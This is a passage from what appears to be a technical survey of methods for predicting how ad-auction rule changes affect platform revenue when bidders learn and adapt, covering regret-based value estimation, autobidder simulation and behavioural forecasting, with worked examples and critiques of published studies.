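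The published version, *Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions*, reports that including the constraint when choosing reserves increases revenue by a further nine percentage points. The researchers then ran another field experiment, in which revenue tended to be highest near the reserves the model recommended. This result is more convincing than a good fit to the original data, because the experiment could have contradicted the model's recommendations.

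It is less certain that a minimum number of impressions caused the higher bids. The treated slots were only part of what advertisers could buy, and some were on the same website as their controls. An advertiser with a fixed total budget could have spent more on the treated slots and less elsewhere. Bids and payments in the treatment group would then rise, as they did in the experiment, but a reserve on every slot would not increase the advertiser's total spending. The two explanations therefore imply different long-run effects for a platform that sells most of what its advertisers buy. The difference matters less to a single publisher, which keeps the extra revenue even if the advertiser spends less on other sites.

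### Predicting the effect of a different quality score

In *Auctions Meet Bandits*, Rashid, Rafieian and Ghili (2026) apply this approach to the question of how much an app store should favour new ads. They study an Android app store in Asia that sells one sponsored position for each search. The store ranks ads much as Google's search auction does, by multiplying each advertiser's bid by a quality score, which here is the store's estimate of how likely the user is to install the app. The winner pays only if the user installs the app, and the price is the lowest bid that would still have won.

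The store has no record for a new ad, so it starts with a prior estimate that 10% of users will install the app, and updates this estimate each time it shows the ad. It also uses Thompson sampling, which draws each quality score at random from the range of plausible values, so that ads with uncertain scores sometimes win and the store can collect data on them.

A high prior on a new ad's quality can raise prices even when that ad loses. Suppose the leading ad has a bid of $5 and a quality score of 0.02, so the product of the two is 0.10. If the runner-up's product is 0.04, the leader pays 0.04/0.02 = $2 per installation. If a new ad then enters with a bid of $2 and a high prior quality score of 0.04, its product is 0.08. It takes second place, and the leader's price rises to 0.08/0.02 = $4.

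Rashid and colleagues wanted to know how revenue would change if the store used a different prior. They took each advertiser's average bid for a keyword as its value, because the auction is second-price with a single position. They estimated installation rates from six months of data, including data on new ads the store had shown to learn about them. Holding the values and installation rates fixed, they simulated one week of auctions for 1,800 keywords, covering about 5 million searches.

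The store earned the most revenue with its existing prior of 10%, out of the priors considered. That was about 32% more than with a prior of 0.2%, which produced the most total value for advertisers and the store. Total value was about 5% lower with the 10% prior because the store more often gave the position to the wrong ad. The revenue difference was largest for keywords where the leading ad usually had a big advantage over its rivals.

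These predictions assume that advertisers bid truthfully and have stable values, and the researchers tested both assumptions. For half of the advertiser–keyword pairs, the standard deviation of bids during the week was less than 4% of the average bid. Letting values vary with each bid barely changed the conclusions. Advertisers didn't lower their bids after a new ad increased their prices.

An advertiser that plans ahead might deliberately lose to a new ad so that the store learns how poorly the ad performs and lowers the ad's score. The advertiser could then win again at a lower price. Rashid and colleagues estimated a model that allows for this and found that 93.6% of the leading advertisers they examined gave no weight to future auctions. Even if advertisers were almost perfectly patient, revenue at the highest prior they simulated would be only about 9% lower than the main model predicted.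 Strong new competitors arrive so often that forcing down one rival's score helps only briefly.

The researchers also accounted for budgets by capping each advertiser's daily spending on a keyword at the most it had spent there in a single day. The caps lowered revenue at every prior, but higher priors still brought in more. This check is fairly weak because an advertiser's true budget may cover many keywords. If a higher prior raises prices on all of them at once, the advertiser could run out of money without reaching the cap on any single keyword.

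The evidence for truthful bidding could also reflect inattention. About 38% of the advertiser–keyword pairs had the same bid all week. An attentive advertiser with a stable value would bid this way, but so would one that had set its bid months earlier and never returned to it. If many advertisers are inattentive, the lack of a response within hours or days is weak evidence of what they would do after several months of different prices. The store already uses the 10% prior, so the 32% gap is its predicted gain from keeping that prior instead of moving to 0.2%. If cheaper installations eventually led advertisers to bid more or increase their budgets, the long-run gap would be smaller.

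## Inferring what bidders want while they are still learning

The equilibrium formula gives the wrong values when bidders haven't finished adapting, because it treats every bid as the best possible one. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) proposed the weaker assumption that a bidder has low regret, meaning that over a period of time it does almost as well as the best fixed bid would have done. The bidder can keep changing its bid, make mistakes and misjudge its rivals, as long as its errors don't cost it too much in total. Many standard learning algorithms guarantee low regret in the long run. Equilibrium bidding does too, so the assumption also covers bidders that have finished adapting.

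### From low regret to a range of values

Suppose each click is worth v to an advertiser, and v stays the same for a week. The advertiser's actual bids bring P clicks at a total cost of C, so its profit is vP − C. The platform can replay the week's auctions with a fixed bid b in place of the advertiser's actual bids, leaving rivals' bids unchanged, to find the clicks P(b) and cost C(b) that b would have brought. If the advertiser's regret is at most ε, then for every b

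vP − C ≥ vP(b) − C(b) − ε.

Let ΔP(b) = P(b) − P be the extra clicks from bidding b, and ΔC(b) = C(b) − C the extra cost. Rearranging gives

v ΔP(b) ≤ ΔC(b) + ε.

The extra clicks from any fixed bid are therefore worth at most their extra cost plus the allowed regret. A bid that would have brought more clicks sets an upper limit on v, and a bid that would have brought fewer sets a lower limit.

For example, an advertiser switches between bids of $1.50 and $3 during the week and gets 100 clicks for $120. Always bidding $1.50 would have brought 80 clicks for $70. That is 20 fewer clicks and a saving of $50, so v is at least (50 − ε)/20. Always bidding $3 would have brought 120 clicks for $160, so v is at most (40 + ε)/20.

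| Allowed regret | Lowest possible value | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $5 | none | none |
| $5 | $2.25 | $2.25 |
| $10 | $2.00 | $2.50 |
| $20 | $1.50 | $3.00 |

No value is consistent with a regret below $5, because the advertiser happened to bid high when clicks were expensive. On a graph of regret against value, the two limits form a V with its lowest point at a value of $2.25, and every point on or above the V is consistent with the data. A full calculation would try every possible bid, and each bid would add a straight boundary, so the set of consistent points is always convex.

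The analyst doesn't know how much regret to allow, so Nekipelov and colleagues also report a single estimate, the value with the smallest regret as a share of the best possible profit. In the example, that value is $2.25, with a regret of $5 out of $110, or 4.5%.

This estimate can be wrong in the same way as the equilibrium formula. Suppose an advertiser with a value of 0.8 has just moved to a first-price auction and still bids 0.8, against rival bids spread evenly between 0 and 1. It makes no profit, but it could make an average of 0.16 per auction by bidding 0.4. A bidder with a value of 1.6 would have no regret about bidding 0.8, so the smallest-regret estimate is 1.6, twice the true value. The range includes the true value only if the analyst allows a regret of at least 0.16, and at 0.16 it runs from 0.8 to 2.6. The method is more useful for a bidder that is experimenting around a good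 bid than for one that hasn't started to adapt.

### Advertisers on Bing

Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to one week of data from Microsoft's Bing search engine. They chose nine accounts of advertisers in one industry who changed their bids often, up to several times an hour, and so probably used software. Each account had many listings. A listing pairs an ad with a keyword and has its own bid.

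In a typical account, about 30% of listings had almost no regret at the best-fitting value. For the rest, the smallest possible regret was spread roughly evenly between 0 and 40% of the profit from the best fixed bid. The researchers interpret this as a mix of listings where bidding had settled and listings where the software was still learning. In one example, a listing with a rising bid had more regret than one with a stable bid. Advertisers bid about 60% of their estimated values on average, and a slightly smaller share on listings with higher regret.

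Nobody outside these companies knew what a click was worth to them, so the data can't show whether the estimates are right. The model also leaves out budgets. The budget-paced advertiser described earlier won every other auction at $2, although each impression was worth $2.90 to it. Winning all 100 auctions would have brought it 50 more impressions for $100 more, and winning none would have saved $100 and lost 50 impressions. The value with the smallest regret is therefore $2, which is $0.90 below the true value. Some of the regret on Bing could also come from values that changed during the week.

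### A laboratory test with known values

Nisan and Noti (2018), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, tested the method on people to whom they had assigned values. They recruited 120 participants in groups of five, who played advertisers competing for five ad positions. Each group played one auction per second for 25 minutes, and participants could change their bids at any time. In each group, they randomly assigned the five players values of 21, 27, 33, 39 and 45 coins per click. Half the groups used a VCG auction, in which bidding one's value is always optimal. The other half used a generalised second-price (GSP) auction, like those for search ads on Google and Yahoo. Half the groups in each format knew their values, and the rest had to work them out from their earnings.

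The participants were the kind of bidders the method is meant for. They changed their bids more and more often as the game went on, even in VCG auctions with known values, but their regret fell with experience, to between 10% and 20% of the best possible profit over the second half of the game.

The table shows how far the estimates from the second half were from the true values, measured as the root mean square of the percentage errors.

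| Auction | Method | Error |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | Smallest regret | 23.4% |
| VCG | Equilibrium: value equals average bid | 23.4% |
| GSP | Smallest regret | 25.5% |
| GSP | Equilibrium: average bid is the best reply to rivals' bids | 28.9% |
| GSP | Equilibrium in every single auction | 30.6% |

The regret-based method did as well as the equilibrium method in VCG auctions and somewhat better in GSP auctions. However, only its advantage over the last method in the table was statistically significant. It did not need a separate theory for each auction format. But an error of around 25% is large for a platform that wants to set a reserve price.

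All the methods were much less accurate for participants with low values. In VCG auctions, the error was about 40% for the lowest value and 13% for the highest. Participants with the lowest value gave up more than half of their possible profit, while those with the highest gave up less than 6%. Nisan and Noti think that people who should have accepted a low position found losing frustrating and kept bidding too high. In GSP auctions, the regret-based estimate of the lowest value was on average 37% too high, which would make it about 29 coins instead of 21. An analyst using that estimate would expect such a bidder to stay in the market at a reserve price of 25 coins, even though each click would cost more than it was worth to the bidder.

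Software doesn't get frustrated, so this bias may be smaller among autobidders. But people still choose their targets, and those people may react to losing in a similar way.

Averaging over many possible values can estimate a bidder's true value more accurately than choosing the single value with the smallest regret. Nisan and Noti (2017), in *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games*, use an average that gives more weight to values that imply less regret. In data from 11 of 12 simple two-player games, this estimate had a lower error than both the smallest-regret and equilibrium estimates. In one of those 11 games, the error was 2.1, compared with 4.2 for smallest regret and 4.4 for equilibrium.

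### Predicting bids when conditions change

A platform needs to know how bids will change, as well as what clicks are worth. In *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, Noti and Syrgkanis (2020) estimated a value and a learning rule for each of several thousand bidders on Bing, using two weeks of data on 13 popular keywords. For each auction, they also had estimates of the clicks and costs that would have resulted from 12 different multiples of the actual bid.

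They first estimated v with the weighted average described above. They then assumed that each bidder updates its bid every hour according to

b_{t+1} = b_t + η u_t′(b_t),

where u_t(b) is the profit that bid b would have made in hour t, u_t′ is its slope and η is a step size. If a slightly higher bid would have made more money in the last hour, the slope is positive and the bidder raises its bid. They chose the η that best matched each bidder's past changes.

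In one test, they predicted the last tenth of each bidder's data, about 20 hours on average. In another, they looked for a change in conditions and selected 762 days on which a total of 260 bidders bid significantly more during the day than they ever had at night. They estimated each model from night-time data and used it to predict the 12 daytime hours. The table shows the average percentage error, excluding outliers.

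| Prediction method | Similar conditions | Night to day |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rule | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| Best reply to the previous hour | 27.4% | 19.7% |
| Random forest, using past bids | 10.4% | 20.3% |
| Prophet, a forecasting program from Facebook | 11.4% | 19.1% |

The machine-learning methods were slightly better when conditions stayed similar, but they kept predicting night-time bids during the day. The learning rule adapted because it used information about clicks and costs. A neural network given the same information was almost as accurate as the learning rule in the night-to-day test, so much of the rule's advantage may have come from that information.

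This is encouraging for rule changes, but bidders are much more familiar with day following night than with a new payment rule. The learning rule also predicted each hour using the clicks and costs that different bids would have brought in the hour before, which already reflected rivals' daytime bids. A platform wouldn't have those figures before launching a new rule, and they would depend on how all the rivals adapt. The platform would have to simulate every bidder at once, and errors in one bidder's predicted bids would affect the predictions for the others.

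The bidders also seemed to want more than profit from clicks. When Noti and Syrgkanis modeled bidders as also preferring a particular level of visibility on the page, the average error in similar conditions fell from 12.0% to 10.8%.

### What a value estimate leaves open

Even a perfect estimate of a bidder's value isn't enough to predict how it will behave under a new rule, because different low-regret algorithms can lead to different outcomes. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes an extreme case in which a seller can capture a buyer's entire gain from trade by changing its prices over time. This can happen when the buyer uses a common type of algorithm that favours whatever has worked best on average so far. Algorithms that meet a stricter standard of regret are much harder to exploit this way.

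Bidders' algorithms may not have low regret. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) simulated how sellers using Q-learning in an online shop responded to a reserve price for a top ad position. Raising the reserve had very little effect while it was below their usual bids. Once it reached those bids, the sellers learned to bid below it, and the platform's revenue dropped sharply. This depended partly on the unusual assumption that the platform gave the position to a random seller for free if every bid was below the reserve. If the platform had left the position empty instead, sellers would have had more reason to meet the reserve.

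An analyst who doesn't want to assume a particular algorithm can look for a range of outcomes. Lomys and Magnolfi (2024), in *Estimation of Games under No Regret*, show that the average behaviour of low-regret players approaches a set of outcomes called Bayes coarse correlated equilibria, though it may never settle on one of them. They used this result to estimate the costs of sellers on Swappa, a marketplace for used smartphones, and found average markups of $21 to $51 per phone. In principle, an analyst could calculate the lowest and highest revenue in the set for a new auction rule, but the range might be too wide to support a decision. The method also suits markets with many sellers better than those with a few, where algorithms may learn to keep prices high.

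Alaei and colleagues propose predicting an advertiser's choices directly. In their model, an advertiser repeatedly chooses among k options, such as ad positions or bids, whose costs the platform can see. If the advertiser chooses a $3 position over a $1 one, the $3 position must be worth at least $2 more to it, with some allowance for regret. After each choice, the algorithm discards any set of values that would imply too much regret, then predicts the option that is best under the largest share of the remaining sets. If the advertiser's total regret over T rounds is at most f(T), the regret of the predicted choices is at most proportional to k⁴(f(T) + 1) log T.

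This works for any low-regret advertiser, whatever its algorithm. But with ten options, k⁴ is 10,000, so the guarantee may be too weak to be useful without a vast amount of data. The guarantee is also about how profitable the predicted choices would be for the advertiser, which isn't the same as predicting revenue correctly. And the platform still needs to know what each option would cost under the new rule, which depends on the other bidders.

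### When the platform runs the autobidder

The problem is easier if the platform supplies the bidding software, because it then knows the algorithm and what the advertiser has asked for. On the Chinese shopping site JD.com, for example, an advertiser can state a target cost per sale and a total budget for a campaign (*TUGB* (2026)). The platform can then simulate a rule change:

1. It takes a record of past ad requests, the predicted value of each impression to each advertiser, and the advertisers' stated budgets and targets.
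2. It runs all the autobidders together under the old rule and checks that spending and revenue match the real market.
3. It runs them again under the new rule until the pacing multipliers settle, or for long enough to average over any cycles.
4. It compares revenue in the two simulations.

Simulation covers both inferences because every simulated bidder faces the new rule and has time to adapt. In the earlier return-target example, a simulation would show the initial rise in spending and the eventual fall.

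The autobidders have to run together because each one changes the prices the others face. According to *Large-Scale Auto-bidding with Nash Equilibrium Constraints* (2025), most bidding algorithms treat rivals' bids as fixed. The simulator in *Auto-bidding in real-time auctions via Oracle Imitation Learning (OIL)* (2024) does too. It replaces one of 48 advertisers with an autobidder, while the others repeat their recorded bids. This may be reasonable for testing one advertiser's software, but in a test of a new auction rule, 47 of the 48 bidders would never adapt.

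Newer simulators let many autobidders respond to one another. In *AuctionNet* (2024), dozens of them compete for artificial ad requests that resemble real ones. *PlatformBid* (2026) includes a test in which every advertiser uses the same new algorithm, as would happen after a platform-wide launch. Both are benchmarks for bidding software, but a platform could use the same kind of simulator to test a new auction rule while keeping the software fixed.

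Large simulations are slow because the auctions have to run in order. When one campaign spends its budget, it leaves the market and changes the outcome of every later auction it would have entered. Suppose advertiser A bids $2, B bids $1, and each has $100 to spend on 100 impressions in a first-price auction. A wins the first 50 and runs out of money, then B wins the other 50, so revenue is $150. If the platform adds a 25% surcharge and bids stay the same, A runs out after 40 impressions and B wins 60, so revenue rises about 17%, to $175. A calculation that kept the same winners would predict a 25% rise.

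Heymann (2025), in *Counterfactual simulations for large scale systems with burnout variables*, speeds this up by first estimating from a sample when each campaign will run out of money. Many computers can then process different parts of the record at the same time. In a test based on a day of Yahoo search bids, with 50% more ad opportunities and unchanged budgets, the method predicted campaigns' spending better than scaling up the previous day's figures did.

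The method is less suited to long-run effects. Except through budgets running out, past auctions can't affect later bids in the model, so it excludes bidders that learn from their results. Heymann also assumes that using prediction models trained under the old rule introduces little bias, but those models may change if the new rule gives advertisers different kinds of impressions.

### Goals the platform can't see

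A stated target may not reveal what an advertiser wants. Suppose an advertiser sets a target cost of $20 per sale and gets 100 sales for $2,000. The platform's simulator shows that a $15 target would have brought 60 sales for $900, and a $25 target 130 sales for $3,250. The regret condition applies to targets as well as bids. If the advertiser has no regret, the 40 sales it would have lost at the $15 target are worth at least the $1,100 it would have saved, or $27.50 each. The 30 extra sales at the $25 target are worth at most the additional $1,250 it would have spent, or about $42 each. So a sale is worth much more to this advertiser than its $20 target.

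That conclusion depends on the advertiser maximising profit. The $20 could instead be a fixed limit from its finance department. Both explanations fit the data, but they predict different responses to a rule that raises prices. An advertiser maximising profit might accept a higher cost per sale, while one with a fixed limit would buy fewer sales. To distinguish them, the platform would need to see how advertisers changed their targets after earlier price changes. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) allows for a much wider range of goals, but this also means that more goals could explain the same behaviour.

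Later changes to budgets are just as hard to simulate. *PlatformBid* models shopping events such as Black Friday, when advertisers increase their budgets sharply. For a new auction rule, the platform would have to predict whether advertisers will change their budgets at all, and it has no record of how they respond to the new prices.

Companies other than the platform run many autobidders, as Aggarwal and colleagues note, and the platform sees only their bids. It could estimate a learning rule for each of these companies, as Noti and Syrgkanis did for advertisers on Bing, and simulate those rules alongside its own software. But a company may respond to a major rule change by rewriting its software, as many did when exchanges moved to first-price auctions. A learning rule estimated from second-price bids would not have predicted the new bid-shading software.

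## Forecasting adaptation with a model of bidder behaviour

A learning rule describes how a bidder adjusts its bids, but bidders can also change their whole way of choosing bids, as many did when they adopted bid-shading software. Toulis and Parkes's method allows for such changes. It sorts bidders into types and uses a short test to estimate how the mix of types is shifting. It then projects the mix to time T for two markets, one where everyone faces the new rule and one where nobody does.

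### The two models

The behavioural model gives the probability that a bidder of a given type takes a given action under a given rule:

P( A_i(t; Z) = a | B_i(t; Z) = b, G_j ).

Here A_i is bidder i's action at time t, B_i is its type (which Toulis and Parkes call its behaviour), Z is the assignment and G_j describes rule j. The temporal model describes how the mix of behaviours changes:

β_j(t; Z) ~ f( · | ψ_j, F_{t−1} ).

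Here β_j is the share of each behaviour among bidders under rule j, F_{t−1} is the history of these shares, and the parameters ψ_j determine how they change. The platform sees only actions, so it has to infer the behaviours.

For example, suppose many bidders with values between 0 and 1 meet in random pairs. Habitual bidders always bid their full value. Calculating bidders make the most profitable bid, which is their full value in a second-price auction and half of it in a first-price auction. Under the second-price rule everyone bids their full value, and revenue averages 1/3. The platform then moves half the bidders to first-price auctions where they meet only each other. At the start 20% are calculating, and each week a fifth of the remaining habitual bidders become calculating.

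| Week | Calculating bidders | Average revenue | Gain over second price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.613 | 84% |
| 4 | 67% | 0.461 | 38% |
| 12 | 95% | 0.356 | 7% |
| 52 | nearly 100% | 0.333 | 0% |

A four-week test ends with an apparent gain of 38%. If the platform can work out from the bids that a fifth of habitual bidders switch each week, it can forecast that the gain will disappear.

### Three assumptions

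To apply what it learns in a partly treated market to a fully treated one, the method assumes that:

1. **The list of behaviours is fixed.** B_i(t; Z) ∈ 𝓑 for every bidder, time and assignment, where 𝓑 is a finite list that the analyst writes in advance.
2. **Assignment does not affect the initial mix.** ρβ₁(0; Z) + (1 − ρ)β₀(0; Z) = β⁽⁰⁾ for every Z, where ρ is the treated share. The two groups may differ by chance, but together they always have the same mix, β⁽⁰⁾.
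3. **Assignment does not affect later changes in the mix, given the rule and the history.** In symbols, Z ⫫ β_j(t; Z) | F_{t−1}, G_j, where ⫫ means "is independent of". Toulis and Parkes call this behavioural ignorability.

A list of behaviours from 2016 might have left out the shading software that bidders later adopted. The initial mix of behaviours could depend on the assignment if bidders know about the change beforehand and prepare more carefully for a full launch than for a small trial.

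Behavioural ignorability is the hardest assumption to defend in an ad market. A software firm has little reason to write a program for a new payment rule that 1% of auctions use, but a strong reason once all auctions use it, so bidders may switch faster after a full launch than they did in the test. Treated bidders who compete with untreated ones also learn which bids succeed in a mixed market. In the 2015 version, Toulis and Parkes list competition between the groups as an open problem.

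A platform can partly check this assumption by testing the same rule several times with different treated shares. If the estimated parameters of the temporal model depend on the share, the assumption is wrong.

### The algorithm

The algorithm simulates many possible histories and gives more weight to those that fit the data:

1. It draws parameters for the temporal model at random from a prior distribution, which describes what the analyst considers plausible before seeing the data. It also draws an initial mix for each test group.
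2. It combines the two initial mixes into β⁽⁰⁾, using the formula in the second assumption.
3. It starts a fully treated market and a fully untreated one from this mix, setting β₁(0; **1**) = β₀(0; **0**) = β⁽⁰⁾. This is the move across assignments.
4. It runs the temporal model from time 0 to T in each market. This is the move across time.
5. It uses the behavioural model to convert each final mix into actions, and the actions into revenue.
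6. It weights each revenue figure by the probability of the actions observed in the test, given the simulated history.
7. It repeats these steps many times and subtracts the weighted average revenue without the new rule from the weighted average with it.

Suppose one simulated history ends with revenue of $0.70 and gives the observed actions a probability of 0.03, while another ends with $0.50 and gives them 0.01. The average revenue, weighted by these probabilities, is (0.03 × 0.70 + 0.01 × 0.50)/0.04 = $0.65.

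Step 6 compares actions from a partly treated market with a simulated history of a fully treated or untreated one. This is reasonable if the two groups start with nearly the same mix and then evolve as they would in a full launch. Small groups can differ more by chance.

Toulis and Parkes prove that the estimate approaches the right answer as the number of repetitions grows, if the three assumptions hold and both models are known. The theorem therefore does not apply when a model is wrong. If the analyst's list leaves out an important behaviour, more repetitions make the estimate more precise but do not correct the error.

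### The laboratory game

To test the method, Toulis and Parkes used data from a 1992 experiment by Rapoport and Boebel on whether people play as game theory predicts. Forty people played a game in pairs, 20 under each of two payoff tables. In each round, a row player and a column player each chose one of five actions at the same time, and the combination determined who won. Under one table, the row player received $10 from the column player for a win and paid $6 for a loss, before scaling. Under the other, the amounts were $15 and $1. Everyone played four periods of 60 rounds.

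The experiment had no platform and no revenue, so Toulis and Parkes assigned a hypothetical fee to each action a player took and counted these fees as revenue. They asked how revenue would change if everyone moved from the first payoff table to the second. They fitted their models to the first three periods and treated the fourth as the long run.

Their behavioural model has three levels of reasoning. A level-0 player chooses at random. A level-1 player assumes that its opponent is level 0, and a level-2 player assumes that its opponent is level 1. Players above level 0 choose by quantal response, which means that they choose better actions more often but not always:

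P(a) = exp(λu_a) / Σ_k exp(λu_k),

where u_a is the payoff the player expects from action a, and λ is its precision. With λ = 0 the choice is random, and with a very large λ the player always chooses the best action.

Against random play, the row player's second action wins 60% of the time, the first 20%, and the other three 40% each. Under the first payoff table, their expected payoffs are $3.60, −$2.80 and $0.40 respectively. With a precision of 0.15, a level-1 row player chooses the second action 31% of the time, the first 12%, and each of the others 19%. A level-1 column player favours its own first action, which loses least often against random play. A level-2 row player favours its first action because it is the only one that beats the column player's first action.

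For the temporal model, they took the logarithms of the ratios between the shares, w_t, which keeps every share positive, and assumed that

w_t = ψ₁ + ψ₂w_{t−1} + ψ₃ε_t,

where ε_t is random noise and ψ₂ determines how much of the previous period's mix carries over. In the 2015 version, the estimated share of level-0 players fell over time, which suggests that people were learning the game.

Toulis and Parkes compared estimates for 25 lists of fees, with each fee drawn at random between 0 and 1. They report a mean squared error of 0.045 for their method, 0.185 for the naive estimate and 0.361 for difference-in-differences.

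The paper also gives the other two methods' results for one list. Charging a $1 fee on the row player's second and fifth actions and the column player's fourth and fifth reproduces these results from the published data, although the printed list differs slightly. The table shows average revenue per round.

| Period | First payoff table | Second payoff table | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.689 | $0.802 | +$0.113 |
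| 2 | $0.745 | $0.721 | −$0.024 |
| 3 | $0.757 | $0.706 | −$0.051 |
| 4 (held out) | $0.671 | $0.725 | +$0.054 |

The true effect is the fourth-period difference, $0.054. The naive estimate is the third-period difference, −$0.051, which has the wrong sign. Difference-in-differences subtracts the first-period difference, $0.113, from the naive estimate and gives −$0.164.

### Weaknesses of the test

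The comparison is unfair to difference-in-differences because there was no period before treatment. Players faced different payoff tables from the first round, so the first-period difference may already include part of the effect. Toulis and Parkes acknowledge that the method is "not perfectly applicable" here. In the 2015 version, they also say this list of fees was "chosen adversarially against the other methods".

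The true effect may be mostly chance. Each game had 10 pairs playing 60 rounds per period. Even if every choice were independent, the fourth-period difference would have a standard error of about $0.038, so an effect of $0.054 is hard to distinguish from zero. The real uncertainty is probably larger because each person made many choices.

A more basic problem is that the two payoff tables give players the same incentives. The gap between winning and losing is $16 in both, and the second table gives the row player $5 more per round in every outcome. In equilibrium, players use their five actions with probabilities 3/8, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 and 1/8 under either table, so the long-run effect on revenue would be zero for any list of fees. The quantal response probabilities also don't change between the tables, because the extra $5 cancels out of the formula. The test therefore can't show whether the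 behavioural model predicts how a rule change alters people's actions, which is the model's main purpose. Here, the model's estimates for the two games can differ only because the two groups' past choices differed.

The three published errors are also hard to interpret. With fees between 0 and $1, the naive estimate could be wrong by at most about $0.12 for any list, so its squared error could not exceed 0.015. The published figure is 0.185, so it can't be in squared dollars. The published action frequencies imply an average squared error of about 0.0007 for the naive estimate and 0.004 for difference-in-differences, compared with about 0.001 for always predicting no effect. The 2015 and 2016 versions report the same three errors although they fit the models differently. The figures may still rank the methods correctly, but they are weak evidence of how much better the new method is.

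The test also covers only inference across time. In the fourth period, each payoff table still applied to half the players, so nobody observed a fully treated population. This matters less than it would in an auction, because players met only opponents under the same table and each half was a complete market. For the same reason, the test does not show whether the method can handle interference between groups.

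The players were people, not bidding software. They changed roles and opponents halfway through, so the four periods may not follow one smooth path. Toulis and Parkes ran only 100 repetitions of the algorithm, with wide priors for all the parameters, so a few well-fitting histories could have received almost all the weight. A theorem about very large numbers of repetitions gives little reason to trust results from 100.

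### Choosing the horizon

The temporal model settles at time T′. If the analyst chooses a T earlier than T′, the estimate describes a market that is still adjusting.

This seems to have happened in Toulis and Parkes's test. In the 2015 estimates, the slower of the mix's two components kept about 80% of its distance from its resting point each period. After three periods, about half of the original distance (0.8³) would remain. The 2016 version allows the coefficient ψ₂ to take any value between −5 and 5, but the mix settles only if ψ₂ is between −1 and 1.

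Setting a later T does not solve the problem, because a small error in the estimated speed of adaptation causes a forecast error that grows over time. Suppose a revenue gain starts at 10% and falls by half a percentage point in the first week, and each weekly fall is a fixed fraction of the one before. The gain settles at 5% if that fraction is 0.90, but eventually disappears if it is 0.95. After four weeks, the gains are 8.3% and 8.1%, a difference too small for most tests to detect. A platform should therefore report forecasts for a range of plausible speeds.

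### Replacing reasoning types with learning algorithms

Toulis and Parkes suggest adding learning algorithms to the method in future work. Each behaviour could then be a kind of bidding software, such as budget pacing or a learning rule for shading bids, instead of a level of reasoning.

Forecasting how budget-paced bidders adapt would require changes to both the behavioural model and the temporal model. A budget-paced bidder's next bid depends on its current multiplier, so the behavioural model would need to include each bidder's internal state as well as its type. The temporal model would need to cover both fast changes in these states and slow changes in the software and goals that advertisers choose. The assumption about the initial mix of bidder types would also have to specify the initial multipliers, because they can determine which equilibrium the market reaches. The platform would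 also have to simulate all the bidders together.

The forecast might have to be a range, because low-regret bidders may never settle on one outcome. According to *Bandit learning in concave N-person games* (2018), their long-run behaviour is much harder to analyse when actions are continuous, as bids nearly are.

Parkes later worked on choosing rules for markets with learning participants. In *Stackelberg POMDP*, Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2022) train a platform's policy by letting the participants adapt first and counting the platform's reward only afterwards, because rewards earned during adaptation could favour a rule that does worse once behaviour has settled. In one simulation, a platform learned which sellers to display while the sellers' pricing algorithms responded, and consumers gained 8.4% more on average than under the best fixed price cap. The method can compare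 two rules after participants adapt, but the designer has to specify the participants' algorithms. Toulis and Parkes instead try to infer behaviour from a short test.

*Just starting out* (Doraszelski, Lewis and Pakes, 2017) provides evidence that learning models can forecast a real market. In November 2005, UK power stations began to set their own prices for a service that keeps the electricity grid's frequency stable, which they had previously provided at a fixed price. Each generating unit submitted a bid every month and was paid that bid when the grid operator used it. The average price doubled within a year, then fell, and settled three and a half to four years after the change.

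In the best learning models, firms expect rivals to bid much as they have recently, re-estimate how strongly demand responds to price as new data arrive, and then choose the most profitable bid. During the 27 months of falling prices, one such model's monthly forecasts missed the average price by £0.28 per megawatt-hour, compared with £0.42 for an equilibrium model with the same estimates of demand. When the learning model had to forecast all 27 months without seeing any new bids, its average error was £0.31. Once prices had settled, the two models did about equally well.

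These forecasts began 16 months after the rule change. During those 16 months, some firms experimented, some copied others and some left their bids alone for months. Doraszelski and colleagues did not try to model this phase, which is the one a platform would see in a short test. They also estimated firms' costs using data from later years, when the market had settled. A platform forecasting in advance would not have those data.

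### Forecasting without behavioural types

A platform can also model changes in the outcome directly, without classifying bidders. Shirani and Bayati (2025), in *On Evolution-Based Models for Experimentation Under Interference*, estimate how each period's outcomes depend on the previous period's outcomes and on who is treated. They then replay the process from the same starting point under a different treatment assignment.

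In a simple version, average revenue y_t depends on its previous level and the treated share p:

y_t = 50 + 0.5y_{t−1} + 8p.

Without treatment, revenue stays at 100. With half the market treated, it rises to 104, 106 and 107 in the first three periods and approaches 108. If the platform can estimate the formula from these figures, it can start again from 100 with p = 1 and forecast that revenue will approach 116.

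This approach also extrapolates across assignments and time. Its key assumption, which is much like behavioural ignorability, is that the same process governs outcomes no matter who is treated. Shirani and Bayati show that the approach can fail if there are strong time trends or if treatment changes how participants affect one another. The straight-line formula above can also be badly wrong, for example if eager reserve prices raise revenue only once every bidder faces them.

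Platforms that have run many experiments may not need to assume how an effect changes over time. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) proposes predicting a new test's long-term effect from its early results and many completed experiments. A platform could use this method to learn how quickly gains from similar rule changes usually fade. The past experiments would need to have run long enough to show the long-term effect. Even then, if they all treated half the market, they would not show the effect of treating everyone.

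Demiroglu partly corrected the overestimates of up to 430% in the simulated subsidy markets by varying the treated share across markets (25%, 50% or 75%) and using estimators that accounted for it. In markets of four to eight firms with random assignment, the machine-learning versions of these estimators came within 10% of the true effect. With 12 or 16 firms, their estimates were 23% to 33% too low, though many of those markets had not settled. When firms learned faster, only 28% to 43% of markets settled even with four to eight firms, so most had no settled behaviour to forecast.

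## General-equilibrium methods that work through market prices

Forecasting how bidders will adapt requires a model of how they choose their bids. A platform may need much less if bidders affect one another only through a few market prices, because a bidder's behaviour then depends on the price of impressions and not on who else faces the new rule. The platform can calculate the effect of treating everyone from three measurements: how the rule changes demand, how far prices must move to rebalance supply and demand, and how bidders respond to those prices. Economists call this a general-equilibrium calculation, as opposed to a partial-equilibrium calculation, which holds prices fixed.

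### One hundred bidders and one price

Suppose 100 bidders share 100 impressions at a single price p. Each bidder spends a fixed amount a, so it buys a/p impressions. A new bidding tool raises a from $1 to $1.10. Since there are 100 impressions, the price settles at total spending divided by 100.

| Bidders with the tool | Price | Treated bidder buys | Untreated bidder buys |
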